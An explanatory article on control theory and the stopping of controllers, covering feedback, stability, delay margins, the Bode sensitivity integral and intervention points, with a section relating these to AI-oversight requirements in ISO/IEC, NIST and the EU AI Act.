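# Control theory and the ability to stop a controller: stability, feedback, actuator limits and intervention points

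## Feedback, stability and what it means to stop a controller

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering changing systems, such as keeping an aircraft level, a boiler at a set pressure or a car at a set speed. An automatic controller is a device or program that does this without a person operating it. Most automatic controllers use feedback, meaning they measure the result of each action and use it to correct the next. Feedback can steady a system that no person could, but it can also push a system past its safe limits, and then somebody has to be able to stop the controller. Whether stopping it helps depends as much on the system as on the controller, and engineers can work out much of the answer in advance.

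### The feedback loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, opens with a heated house, which has all the parts of a feedback control system. The air outside is at 50°F, and a thermostat controls a gas furnace. At six in the morning the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat is meant to hold, rises from 55°F to 65°F. Because the room is now too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than heat escapes through the walls and roof. The thermostat shuts the furnace off when the room is a little above 65°F. The room then cools to a little below 65°F, and the cycle starts again.

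The house is the plant, the system being controlled. A sensor inside the thermostat measures the room temperature. The controller is the logic that compares this reading with the setpoint and determines whether the furnace should run. The furnace and its valve are the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois define the control law as the rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals. Here, that rule turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Some textbooks, including Pearson's, count the actuator as part of the plant. For stopping a controller, it is more useful to treat the actuator and the plant separately, because the link between the controller and the actuator is often the easiest place to cut.

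The signals travel from the room to the sensor, to the controller, to the furnace and back to the room. Engineers call this a closed loop. A plant that runs without feedback from a controller is in open loop, as the house would be if its furnace burned at a fixed rate whatever the temperature.

A second example in the same chapter, a car's cruise control, shows why people accept the extra machinery that feedback needs. At 65 mph, one degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade reduces it by 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone loses the full 5 mph on that hill. A controller that reads the speedometer and multiplies the error by ten loses about 0.05 mph. Feedback reduces the effect of the hill by a factor of 101, which is one plus the loop gain of 100 (the controller's gain of 10 times the plant's gain of 10).

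That calculation ignores the time the car, the engine and the sensor take to respond. With these delays, a higher gain can make control worse, and past some point the loop becomes unstable. Most people have heard this instability as the squeal of a public-address system, which occurs when the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeakers and the system amplifies it repeatedly.

A loop can also fail because its measurement doesn't represent what it is meant to control. A thermostat beside a lit fireplace leaves the rest of the house cold because it measures only the warm air near the fire. The textbook retells a story, perhaps too neat to be true, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

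### Stability in one equation

A system is stable at its operating point if a small disturbance causes only a small deviation. Engineers usually also want the deviation to die away, as it does when a hanging pendulum is nudged. In an unstable system, such as a broom standing on its handle, even a tiny deviation grows.

The smallest model that captures the difference has one variable:

dx/dt = a·x + u

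Here x is the deviation from the operating point, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and u is the push from the actuators. The number a belongs to the plant. It is the growth rate, and it fixes what the deviation does when nobody pushes. With u = 0 the solution is

x(t) = x(0)·e^(a·t)

where x(0) is the deviation at the start. If a is negative, the deviation shrinks, and it halves every 0.69/|a| (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If a is zero, it stays where it is. If a is positive, it doubles every 0.69/a. Take a = 0.5 per second, the value for the unstable plant in all the worked numbers that follow. The doubling time is then 1.39 seconds. A deviation of 1 becomes 2 after 1.39 seconds, 4 after 2.77 seconds, 8 after 4.16 seconds, and about 148 after ten seconds. Starting closer to the operating point helps less than one might hope. A deviation a hundred times smaller follows the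 same curve, only 9.2 seconds later.

For the house, a is negative. Suppose the furnace burns at the constant rate that balances the heat loss at 65°F, and the room is one degree too warm. A warmer room loses more heat through the walls, so it cools back to 65°F without any correction from the furnace.

Suppose a controller pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, u = −k·x. The equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)·x, so the loop behaves like a plant whose growth rate is a − k. For the unstable plant with a = 0.5, a controller with k = 1 gives a growth rate of −0.5, and a deviation that used to double every 1.39 seconds now halves in that time. The plant itself has not changed, so the loop is stable only while the controller keeps acting.

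This simplified model has no delay and no limit on the controller's output, and with a single variable it cannot oscillate. Real plants have many variables and therefore many growth rates, and a single positive rate makes the plant unstable. They also follow a linear equation only near the operating point. Still, the sign and size of the largest growth rate are the first things to check when asking what happens if somebody stops the controller.

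### When stopping is the cure and when it is the accident

The Pearson chapter describes two sources of instability. The plant itself may be unstable. A Segway, the two-wheeled vehicle on which the rider stands, falls over as soon as someone turns off its control. Or the plant may be stable, and the feedback makes it diverge in what the textbook calls a "vicious circle". In the model, switching off the controller lets the first kind of plant diverge and stops the second from diverging.

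| Plant's growth rate a (per second) | Controller's push u | Deviation while the controller runs | Deviation after the controller is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (stable) | −1·x | halves every 0.46 s | halves every 1.39 s |
| −0.5 (stable) | +1·x | doubles every 1.39 s | halves every 1.39 s |
| +0.5 (unstable) | −1·x | halves every 1.39 s | doubles every 1.39 s |
| +0.5 (unstable) | −0.2·x | doubles every 2.31 s | doubles every 1.39 s |

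If the plant is stable and the controller pushes against deviations, switching the controller off only reduces performance somewhat. If the plant is stable but the controller pushes in the same direction as the deviation, the controller is the sole cause of the problem, and switching it off fixes it. If the plant is unstable and a sound controller is holding it steady, switching the controller off lets deviations grow and causes an accident.

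The last line of the table is the most treacherous case. The controller is too weak to stabilize the system, but it still slows the divergence. An operator who sees the system running away will want to switch the controller off, but the deviation would then grow faster. The plant needs a better controller quickly.

The table also shows that an unstable plant under a sound controller settles at exactly the same rate as a stable plant with no controller, so the deviation alone cannot distinguish them. Years of smooth running are therefore no evidence that a controller is safe to switch off, since it may be the only thing keeping the plant stable. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing either the controller's output as well as the plant's behaviour, or the physics of the plant. Stein (2003) calls controllers of unstable plants "operationally critical" and gives the example of the X-29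 research aircraft. In some flight conditions, its deviations would grow at a rate of about 6 per second without control, doubling every 0.12 seconds.

### Cutting out, opposing and replacing

"Stopping" a controller can mean several things, and they have different effects on the plant. Let u_c be the controller's push and u_o the push of an override, which is any person or device that can act against the controller or in its place:

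dx/dt = a·x + u_c + u_o

Cutting out a controller means setting u_c to zero and putting nothing in its place. In the house example, this happens when someone closes the gas supply. The plant then follows its own growth rate, whether the result is good or bad.

Opposing a controller means leaving it running and pushing against it. Feedback counteracts that push as it would any other disturbance. If someone who is too hot opens the windows while the furnace is burning, the thermostat registers the falling temperature and keeps the furnace on for longer. In the cruise-control example, a drag that would slow the car by 5 mph in open loop slows it by only about 0.05 mph when the controller is running. Opposition starts to have a substantial effect only when the actuator reaches its limit and cannot push any harder.

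How hard the override must push also depends on the plant. Suppose the harmful controller from the table applies u_c = +1·x, and the override pushes back in proportion to the deviation. If the plant is stable with a = −0.5, the override reduces the deviation as long as it pushes more than half as hard as the controller, because the plant also reduces the deviation on its own. If the plant is unstable with a = +0.5, the override must push more than one and a half times as hard as the controller.

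Replacing a controller means removing its push and letting another control law take over, such as a second thermostat or a person working the gas valve by hand. An unstable plant always needs this replacement immediately. In the model, a gap of 1.39 seconds between the old controller and the new one doubles any existing deviation.

Turning the thermostat's dial down usually shuts the furnace off, but it is none of these, because it works only as long as the controller follows the dial. A new setpoint is a command to the controller, and an override has to work even when the controller does not follow commands.

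### The claim that large automated systems need intervention points

Regulators and standards bodies now routinely ask for such overrides, especially for AI. These demands are based on the claim that a large automated system needs built-in intervention points, places in its design where a person or a device can disconnect, oppose or replace the controller.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) warns that an AI system acting without any external intervention, control or oversight can have unwanted consequences, and advises designers to consider the exact points at which control can be transferred. It calls the authorised human or other outside agent the "controller" and treats the AI system as the thing under control, whereas in an aircraft or a market the AI system would more often be the controller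 and the human would override it. A "control point" is a part of the system's interface where controls can be applied, such as a switch or a function, and is close to an intervention point. "Engagement" means taking over a set of control points and "disengagement" means releasing them. A "transfer of control" consists of both and does not itself include any action on the system, a sensible distinction because someone can take control without knowing what to do with it.

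NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute, makes the same demand for two of the three ways of stopping a controller. It asks organisations for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Superseding a system means replacing it, and disengaging or deactivating it means cutting it out. The guidance does not mention the third way, opposing the system, which the cruise control example suggests is unlikely to work.

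Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state". ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count every uncertain state as unsafe. A stable plant may reach a safe state by itself once the controller is off, but this is not guaranteed. An unheated house, for example, can settle at a temperature below freezing, which will burst its pipes. An unstable plant will not settle near its operating point unless someone has built a means of bringing it to rest there, so a button that only switches off the controller does not bring it to a safe state.

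Control theory supports the claim. Good feedback counteracts outside disturbances, so an override that wasn't designed into the system may achieve very little, and an unstable plant leaves no time to devise one. But control theory also shows that an intervention point can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The claim therefore holds only under certain conditions, which depend on the plant.

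To judge whether an automated system can be stopped, a person should first ask what the plant does when the controller is off. If it comes safely to rest by itself, most of the later questions are already settled. If the system is diverging, the next question is whether the feedback is the cause. The person should then ask how far the system can drift before the available actuators can no longer bring it back, and whether it starts to oscillate when they reach their limits. The remaining questions are how soon an intervention must come, whether the stop should disconnect, oppose or replace the controller, and who or what can take over by a route that still works when the controller has failed.

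## Checking what happens when the controller is switched off

Before fitting a stop button, engineers have to find out what the plant will do when the controller is switched off. The plant may be unstable on its own. The loop may become unstable while an operator is turning the controller down, or the controller's internal state may grow without limit once its output no longer reaches the plant. An engineer with a model of the system can check for each of these problems by calculation.

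It helps to define "off" first, because switching an industrial controller to manual normally leaves the valve where it was, whereas cutting the power may close it or open it fully. In the equation dx/dt = a·x + u, u = 0 means that the actuator stays at the setting that balances the plant at its operating point. If the actuator goes to any other setting, even a stable plant will move to a new resting point, and someone has to check that this point is safe.

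### Is the plant stable alone?

To find the growth rates of a plant with several variables, engineers write one equation per variable and look for motions in which all the variables change together as e^(λt). The values of λ that allow such a motion are the plant's eigenvalues. For a broom standing on its handle, with tilt x₁, tilting speed x₂ and a unit of time that keeps the numbers simple, the equations are

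dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁

Substituting e^(λt) gives λ² = 1, so λ is +1 or −1. The value −1 describes a broom pushed towards the upright at exactly the speed that brings it to rest there. Any error in the push adds a term that grows as e^t, and the broom falls. In real units the positive eigenvalue is √(g/L), as Stein notes for a stick of length L with all its mass at the end, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Shorter sticks therefore fall faster. The eigenvalue is 3.1 per second for a one-metre stick, whose tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds, and 5.7 per second for a 30-centimetre stick, whose tilt doubles every 0.12 seconds.

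Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers. The real part is then the growth rate and the imaginary part sets the frequency of oscillation, so a plant with eigenvalues −0.1 ± 2i swings back and forth by amounts that slowly shrink toward zero.

Control engineers more often speak of poles, the values of s at which the plant's transfer function, the formula that relates its output to its input, becomes infinite. A textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare counts a pole with a positive real part as unstable because it adds an exponentially growing term to the output. The chapter also counts a pole with a real part of zero as unstable, because a bounded input can then make the output grow without limit. For example, a tank whose inflow exceeds its outflow by one litre a minute gains 60 litres an hour until it overflows, although the volume doesn't grow exponentially.

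The poles of a plant's transfer function are the same numbers as its eigenvalues, except that a motion cancels out of the transfer function if the chosen actuator cannot excite it or the chosen sensor cannot register it. For this reason, *On the Implementation of Two-Parameter Stabilizing Controllers Using Stable-Block Input-Output Feedback Structures* (di Sciascio, 2026) calls a loop internally stable only if no component hides an unstable motion and bounded signals injected anywhere produce bounded signals everywhere. Anyone judging whether a controller can be safely switched off should compute the eigenvalues of the whole plant, not just the poles of the path that the controller uses.

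Industrial processes usually remain stable when the controller is switched off. When a young engineer asked in an International Society of Automation column what makes processes unstable with their controllers in manual, McMillan began by pointing out that most processes regulate themselves because they contain negative feedback of their own. A house, for example, loses more heat as it gets warmer.

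Eigenvalues describe only small deviations, however. For larger ones, engineers use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a quantity V that behaves like stored energy, zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. Wherever V keeps falling without outside help, the plant is on its way back. Take a plant with a growth rate of −0.5 near its operating point and an extra term that matters only further out:

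dx/dt = −0.5·x + x³
V = x², so dV/dt = −x²·(1 − 2x²)

V falls as long as x lies between −0.71 and 0.71. Switching off the controller is therefore safe at x = 0.6, where the plant returns to zero, but not at x = 0.8, where it runs away, even though the eigenvalue is the same negative number in both cases. The method's drawback is that there is no general recipe for finding V. The plant's physical energy is a good first guess. Failing to find a V does not prove that the plant is unstable.

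### Is the loop stable at partial strength?

Cautious operators often turn a controller down before switching it off. If the plant is unstable, they can only turn it down so far before the deviation starts to grow. In the model with a = 0.5 and control u = −1·x, this happens below half strength.

Some loops are stranger, because they are stable at full strength, harmless when off and unstable in between. Engineers call a loop conditionally stable if lowering its gain can make it unstable. Consider a loop whose growth rates are the real parts of the roots of

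s(s + 1)² + K(s + 6)² = 0

where K is the strength of the controller and K = 3 is full strength. With K = 0 the roots are 0, −1 and −1, so the plant alone neither runs away nor fully returns. Taking seconds as the unit of time, the largest growth rate changes with K as follows.

| Controller strength | Largest growth rate (per second) | What a deviation does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (K = 3) | −0.79 | swings halve every 0.9 s |
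| 50% | −0.22 | swings halve every 3.1 s |
| 15% | +0.02 | swings double every 34 s |
| 5% | −0.04 | swings halve every 16 s |
| 0% | 0 | settles at an offset and stays there |

The loop is unstable when the controller runs at roughly 8% to 22% of full strength. If an operator turns the controller down slowly and pauses at 15% to check on the plant, the loop will oscillate, which the stop was meant to prevent.

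The cause is the lag around the loop. Each trip around the loop delays a signal and changes its size, by amounts that depend on its frequency. Stability usually depends on the lag at the crossover frequency, where the signal comes back at its original size. The feedback opposes a deviation if that lag is less than half a cycle and reinforces it if the lag is more. Lowering the gain lowers the crossover frequency, which in a conditionally stable loop moves into a band where the lag exceeds half a cycle.

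Designers sometimes accept conditional stability on purpose. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Stability* (2013), a loop gain that falls steeply over a range of frequencies suppresses disturbances strongly while keeping the crossover frequency fairly low. The same lecture warns that such a loop can behave well until an actuator reaches its limit, which lowers the effective gain even if no one changes the controller's settings.

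An engineer can check what happens at switch-off by multiplying the controller's output in the model by every factor from one down to zero and computing the largest growth rate each time. If the system is unstable over some range of factors but the plant is stable alone, the stop should cut the controller out at once rather than fade it out. If the plant is unstable alone, both fading and cutting fail, and another controller has to take over.

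### Is the controller stable alone?

A controller also has an internal state, such as a running total of past errors, with its own growth rates. While the loop is closed, the plant's response can keep an unstable internal state bounded. If someone disconnects the output but leaves the controller running, that state grows until the software reaches its numerical limits. Reconnecting the output later may make the actuator push as hard as it can.

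Designers avoid such controllers where they can. Di Sciascio lists their drawbacks, which include conditional stability, sensitivity to actuator limits, fragility when a loop fails, and trouble at start-up and reset. Designers make an exception for controllers that deliberately add up past errors, which have a growth rate of exactly zero.

For some plants, though, no stable controller will do. Youla, Bongiorno and Lu (1974), in *Single-loop feedback-stabilization of linear multivariable dynamical plants*, worked out which plants these are. Their condition involves the plant's zeros, the values of s at which its transfer function is zero. A stable controller can stabilise the plant exactly when an even number of real poles lies between every pair of zeros on the positive real axis, with infinity included as a possible zero. The plant

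P(s) = (s − 1) / (s(s − 2))

fails the condition. It has zeros at 1 and at infinity, and the single pole at 2 lies between them. The controller 20(s − 0.1)/(s − 14) does stabilise it, but has a pole of its own at +14. With the loop open, the plant's deviation doubles every 0.35 seconds and the controller's internal state doubles every 0.05 seconds.

A short argument shows why no cleverer design escapes this. Write the controller as r(s)/q(s). The growth rates of the closed loop come from the roots of

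p(s) = s(s − 2)·q(s) + (s − 1)·r(s)

If the loop is stable, p has no positive real root, so it has the same sign for all positive s. At s = 1 the second term is zero and p equals −q. At very large s the first term dominates and p has the same sign as q. So q must change sign somewhere above s = 1, and every controller that stabilises this plant therefore has an unstable real pole greater than 1.

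In *Algebraic Design Techniques for Reliable Stabilization*, Vidyasagar and Viswanadham (1982) treat lost sensors, severed loops and software breakdowns as changes in the plant, and ask whether one controller can stabilize the original plant and all the altered ones. A completely severed loop is equivalent to a plant that does not respond at all, and the system then remains stable only if the controller is stable by itself.

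Adding a second sensor or actuator often removes the need for an unstable controller. In the version of the condition for several inputs and outputs, a zero counts only if it blocks every path through the plant at once, and few plants with several paths have two such zeros. *Robust Instability Radius for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this version to test whether any stable addition could stabilize an unstable network. Where an unstable controller is still necessary, di Sciascio shows how to build it from stable blocks joined in an internal loop. If that loop takes its signal from the actuator, a cut at the actuator also opens the loop and leaves only stable blocks running. In any other design, the stop should also freeze or reset the controller's internal state.

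### Operationally critical controllers

One theme of Gunter Stein's 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* was what an unstable plant means for the people who depend on its controller. Stein, an engineer with long experience at Honeywell and an adjunct professor at MIT, gave it as the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society. The society's magazine printed it in 2003, and Lund University made it a key part of all its courses on control system design.

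The lecture rests on three facts. Unstable plants are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that can be calculated. Controllers of unstable plants are operationally critical. Because actuators have limits, a loop with an unstable component is stable only within some distance of its operating point.

In aviation, an operationally critical controller is called "flight critical". According to Stein, if it fails, "you eject or you die." Holding or replaying the last good commands does not help, because small errors grow. In the model with a = 0.5, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of an ordinary computer, grows to 1 in 74 seconds.

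The controller therefore has to be more reliable than its parts. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. Designers therefore run several copies of the controller, called channels, and have them vote. A system needs 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures, so that the f + 1 working channels can outvote the failed ones. If each of three channels has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about three in 100 million.

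That figure holds only if the channels fail independently, but identical channels share every design error. The Space Shuttle therefore backed up its four identical computer channels with a fifth, dissimilar one. Voting also requires the channels to agree closely. Controllers with an unstable internal state are the most dangerous to disconnect, and they are also among the hardest to back up. Their copies drift apart, because each receives slightly different sensor noise, unless the designers link them to process identical data.

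The Airbus A320 is an example of a plant that stays stable when its controller fails. It is a fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning that only computers and wires connect the pilot's sidestick to the main control surfaces. If the computers fail, Stein explains, the aircraft can continue to cruise, and the crew can bring it down with a mechanical trim system. This system has low authority, meaning that the largest push it can give is small, but a small push is enough because the aircraft mostly steadies itself. A pilot of the Gripen, an unstable fighter whose prototype diverged about half as fast as the X-29, would not have this option.

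Even so, Stein counts the A320 among the dangerous systems. Losing all control functions just before touchdown in an automatic landing could be catastrophic, because the aircraft would have too little height and time to settle. A negative growth rate is a good reason to expect that switching off the controller will be safe, but the plant also needs enough time and space to settle.

### Why the answer changes

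A plant can be stable without its controller at one operating point and unstable at another. The plant dx/dt = −0.5·x + x³ has a growth rate of −0.5 at x = 0, so small deviations shrink. A constant push of 0.125 can balance it at x = 0.5, but there the growth rate is +0.25 and small deviations double every 2.8 seconds. An aircraft's stability also changes with speed, because the point where lift acts moves. The X-29 was slightly unstable at supersonic speeds and severely unstable at subsonic ones. The engineer has to repeat the check for every load, speed and configuration in which someone might switch the controller off.

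The plant also changes over the years, partly because the controller works so well. Stein recounts that before engineers trusted automatic flight control, they arranged the wings, tail and weight of most aircraft to make them stable in every condition. The tail of a stable aircraft pushes downwards to balance the wings, which wastes lift, and the tail's weight reduces the payload. Once a computer can do the balancing, designers give up some of the stability to save weight and drag. After that, nobody can safely switch off a controller that was once optional, even if its code has not changed.

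Where the fallback is a person, the check has to include that person. An operator who has not run the plant by hand for five years will probably react more slowly and less accurately than the one who passed the test when the plant was new. There may then be nobody on the shift who can keep the plant stable, even though its eigenvalues are unchanged and a practised operator could still do it. Staff who have left a task to an AI system may also become slower and less accurate at it.

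### Testing without equations

Many plants have no reliable equations, and the easiest evidence to get is then in old operating records. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002) point out in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* that an unstable plant needs active use of its actuators. Such a plant therefore cannot stay near its operating point for long once an actuator has stopped moving. If a valve once stuck for ten minutes and the temperature hardly changed, the plant almost certainly has no instability, under those operating conditions, that would double a deviation within seconds.

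Engineers can also test the plant without opening the loop. They add a small oscillation to the actuator's command and compare the plant's input with its output. The closed loop keeps both signals bounded even if the plant is unstable, so the test can cover a range of frequencies. A model fitted to the results shows whether the plant has unstable poles. Engineers measured the stability margins of the X-29 in flight.

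A staged switch-off is more direct and more dangerous. The team freezes the actuator for a short interval, with the controller set to reconnect automatically if the deviation passes a set limit, and lengthens the interval only if the deviation shrinks. The test should begin with a small, deliberate push so that any growth is large enough to detect. For example, if sensor noise hides every deviation below 0.1, the model's unstable plant will look stable in a five-second test that starts from 0.001, because the deviation takes 9.2 seconds to grow a hundredfold and reach 0.1.

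To test the controller at partial strength, the team lowers the gain in steps and times how long a disturbance takes to die away. In the conditionally stable loop above, a swing takes 0.9 seconds to halve at full gain and 3.1 seconds at half gain. The team should stop lowering the gain at that point, well before the unstable band.

All these tests use small deviations, and a plant or loop that responds well to them can still respond badly to larger ones. Stein shows a simulation of an X-29 controller with limits on how fast the control surfaces can move. Small commands produced ordinary responses. Once commands were large enough to drive the surfaces to their maximum speed, a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge. A team studying large disturbances has to test them on a simulator or an expendable copy of the plant.

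Switching off one controller among many can mislead in a different way, because the others compensate. If a house has ten heaters on separate thermostats and each thermostat is switched off in turn, the other nine heaters keep the house warm, so every thermostat seems dispensable. These tests don't show how cold the house would get if a power cut or a shared software fault stopped all ten at once.

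## Finding out whether the feedback itself causes the instability

The harmful controller in the earlier examples pushed in the same direction as the deviation, a mistake that usually shows up as soon as someone turns the system on. Delay can do the same harm, but it is harder to notice. A controller can oppose every deviation it measures and still drive a stable plant out of bounds, because the deviation may have changed sign by the time the push takes effect. Engineers can calculate how much delay a loop can have before it becomes unstable, and they can use the same calculation to predict what the resulting oscillation will look like in the operating record.

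### When the correction comes too late

Take a plant with a growth rate of zero, which stays where it is when nothing pushes it, and a controller that reacts to the deviation it measured τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the controller's gain and τ is the delay. Without the delay, the deviation would shrink steadily and never overshoot. The delay makes the controller respond to an old deviation, so it keeps pushing after the actual deviation reaches zero, and the plant overshoots. The same thing then happens in the opposite direction. The loop is stable only while kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

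| Gain k (per second) | Delay τ | kτ | Time for one full swing | What the swings do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 | 4.7 s | halve every 2.2 s |
| 1 | 2 s | 2 | 7.5 s | double every 8.0 s |
| 0.5 | 2 s | 1 | 9.4 s | halve every 4.4 s |

A loop with a gain of 1 is therefore stable with a one-second delay but unstable with a two-second delay. Halving the gain makes it stable again at the longer delay.

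The limit is the point at which a swing keeps going without growing or shrinking. Suppose the deviation is x = cos(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. Its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt), and the controller supplies −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two match only if k = ω and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2. The controller then pushes hardest as the deviation passes through zero. At the limit, one full swing lasts exactly four delays, which is useful when reading a record.

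The same thing happens in living cells, where a gene's product can suppress its own production after a delay. *Stochastic switching of delayed feedback suppresses oscillations in genetic regulatory systems* (2023) describes a model of such a loop that cannot start to oscillate without the delay. The model settles with a delay of 0.6 time units and oscillates with a delay of 1.2.

### The Nyquist criterion and the two margins

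Real loops contain several lags, and solving their equations directly is often impractical. Engineers can instead use the Nyquist criterion to predict whether the closed loop will be stable from how the loop behaves when open. According to *The Nyquist Diagram*, a tutorial from the University of Alberta, the criterion works whether or not the system is stable in open loop.

An engineer can imagine cutting the loop at one point, feeding in a steady oscillation, and measuring the size and lag of the signal that returns. Each frequency gives one point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre is the size of the returning signal relative to the input, and its angle is the lag. The points for all frequencies and their mirror image form a curve. The point −1 represents a signal that returns at its original size and half a cycle late. Because the controller reverses what it measures, this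 signal arrives back in step with itself and continues with no outside input.

If the plant and the controller are both stable alone, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not go around −1. If they have unstable poles, the curve has to go around −1 once anticlockwise for each of them. This is why turning down the controller of an unstable plant is dangerous: the curve shrinks until it no longer reaches around the point. (A plant with a growth rate of exactly zero counts as stable here, as long as the curve takes a small detour around zero frequency.)

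In the delayed loop, a signal of frequency ω returns at k/ω times its original size. The plant makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, and a delay of τ seconds adds ωτ radians. With k = 1, the signal returns at its original size when ω is 1 radian per second. At that frequency, a one-second delay adds 57°, for a total lag of 147°. The phase margin is the 33° left before the lag reaches half a cycle, or 180°, and another 0.57 seconds of delay would use it up. With a two-second delay, the lag is 205°, so the phase margin is −25° and the loop is unstable.

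The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. With the one-second delay, the lag reaches 180° at 1.57 radians per second, where the signal returns at 0.64 of its original size. The gain can therefore rise by a factor of 1.57. With the two-second delay, the factor is 0.79, so the gain must fall by at least 21% to make the loop stable.

Flight control specifications typically require a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two, in both directions, according to Grauer's NASA study, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. The loop with a one-second delay is stable but fails both requirements. Grauer also warns that a loop can have two good margins and still be weak, because each margin allows for a change in gain or in lag but not in both at once. The shortest distance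 between the curve and −1, which he calls the stability margin, covers every combination of the two changes. It is 0.32 in this loop, below the 0.5 to 0.75 typically recommended in aerospace.

### Delay in a plant that is already unstable

An unstable plant keeps diverging while the correction is on its way, so it tolerates less delay:

dx/dt = a·x − k·x(t − τ)

The gain must exceed a, since a weaker push could not hold the plant even without delay. Suppose it exceeds a only slightly, so that the deviation changes slowly. The old measurement x(t − τ) is then roughly x − τ·dx/dt, and the equation becomes

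(1 − kτ)·dx/dt = (a − k)·x

The right-hand side pushes the deviation back, but the deviation shrinks only if kτ is also below 1. Since k is almost equal to a, aτ must be below 1.

A stronger push does not help. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the exact limit, which is that τ must stay below

arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

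and they prove that this limit falls as the gain rises. It is always less than 1/a. As a approaches zero it becomes π/(2k), the limit for the first delayed loop. For the unstable plant with a = 0.5 per second, no gain works once the delay reaches two seconds, and the usable range narrows well before that.

| Delay | Gains that hold the plant with a = 0.5 (per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.50 to 2.83 |
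| 1 s | 0.50 to 1.27 |
| 1.5 s | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 1.9 s | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| 2 s or more | none |

For each range, a gain below it lets the deviation keep growing in one direction, while a gain above it makes the plant swing back and forth by growing amounts.

These limits apply to a controller that only multiplies the latest measurement by a fixed gain, and a more elaborate controller can tolerate longer delays. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reviews results for any linear controller with fixed settings that has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the plant has a single real unstable pole, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a, or four seconds for a = 0.5. For most plants with several unstable poles, nobody yet knows the exact maximum.

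If the delay is known and constant, the controller can overcome even this limit by predicting what the deviation will be when its push arrives. Kunisch and Rodrigues use a predictor that takes the current estimate of the deviation, calculates how much it will grow during the delay, and adds the effect of pushes already on their way. Errors in the estimate grow too. With a = 0.5 and a delay of three seconds, the predictor multiplies every measurement error by 4.5. It also depends on knowing a and the delay accurately.

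### Bode's integral: what better control costs

Stability margins show how close a loop is to oscillating, but even a stable loop can make disturbances worse. Engineers measure this effect with the sensitivity S, which is the deviation with the controller running divided by the deviation without it, for a disturbance of a given frequency. The cruise control from the first section has a sensitivity of 1/101 on a long, steady hill. A sensitivity above 1 means that feedback increases the deviation at that frequency. The peak sensitivity, the largest value of S over all frequencies, equals one divided by the stability margin.

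The delayed loop with k = 1 and τ = 1 second reduces a slow disturbance, with a cycle of 63 seconds, to a tenth of its original size, but it amplifies a disturbance with a cycle of 4.6 seconds by a factor of 3.1. Halving the gain lowers the peak amplification to 1.6 but reduces the slow disturbance only to a fifth of its original size.

Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published the general rule behind this exchange in 1945. In its modern form, which Zheng (2024), in *Fundamental Limits*, teaches to engineering students, it reads

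∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π·Σp

where Σp is the sum of the real parts of all the unstable poles in the loop. The rule holds for every linear controller that stabilizes the plant, provided the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in any physical loop. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If nothing in the loop is unstable, the right-hand side is zero and the two areas cancel exactly. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

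Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. An unstable plant starts with a pile of size πp that the designer has to put somewhere. Unstable poles in the controller add to the pile. The plant from the previous section that needed an unstable controller had one pole at 2, and its controller added another at 14, raising the sum of the unstable poles from 2 to 16.

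Stein argues that the added sensitivity to disturbances, which he calls "dirt", can't be spread thinly enough over an infinite range of frequencies to be negligible. That would require the loop to respond exactly as designed over the whole range, and physical loops don't, because computers sample, structures bend and actuators lag. He calls the frequency up to which the loop can be relied on the available bandwidth, Ωa. All the dirt has to fit below Ωa, so the effect of an unstable pole depends mainly on how fast the pole is relative to Ωa.

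This explains why short sticks are hard to balance. If the sensitivity is the same at all frequencies up to Ωa, it is at least e^(πp/Ωa) by Bode's rule. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth, Ωa, at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The smallest possible peak sensitivity is then 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick. At 4.2, small errors in the person's reactions are enough to make the stick fall.

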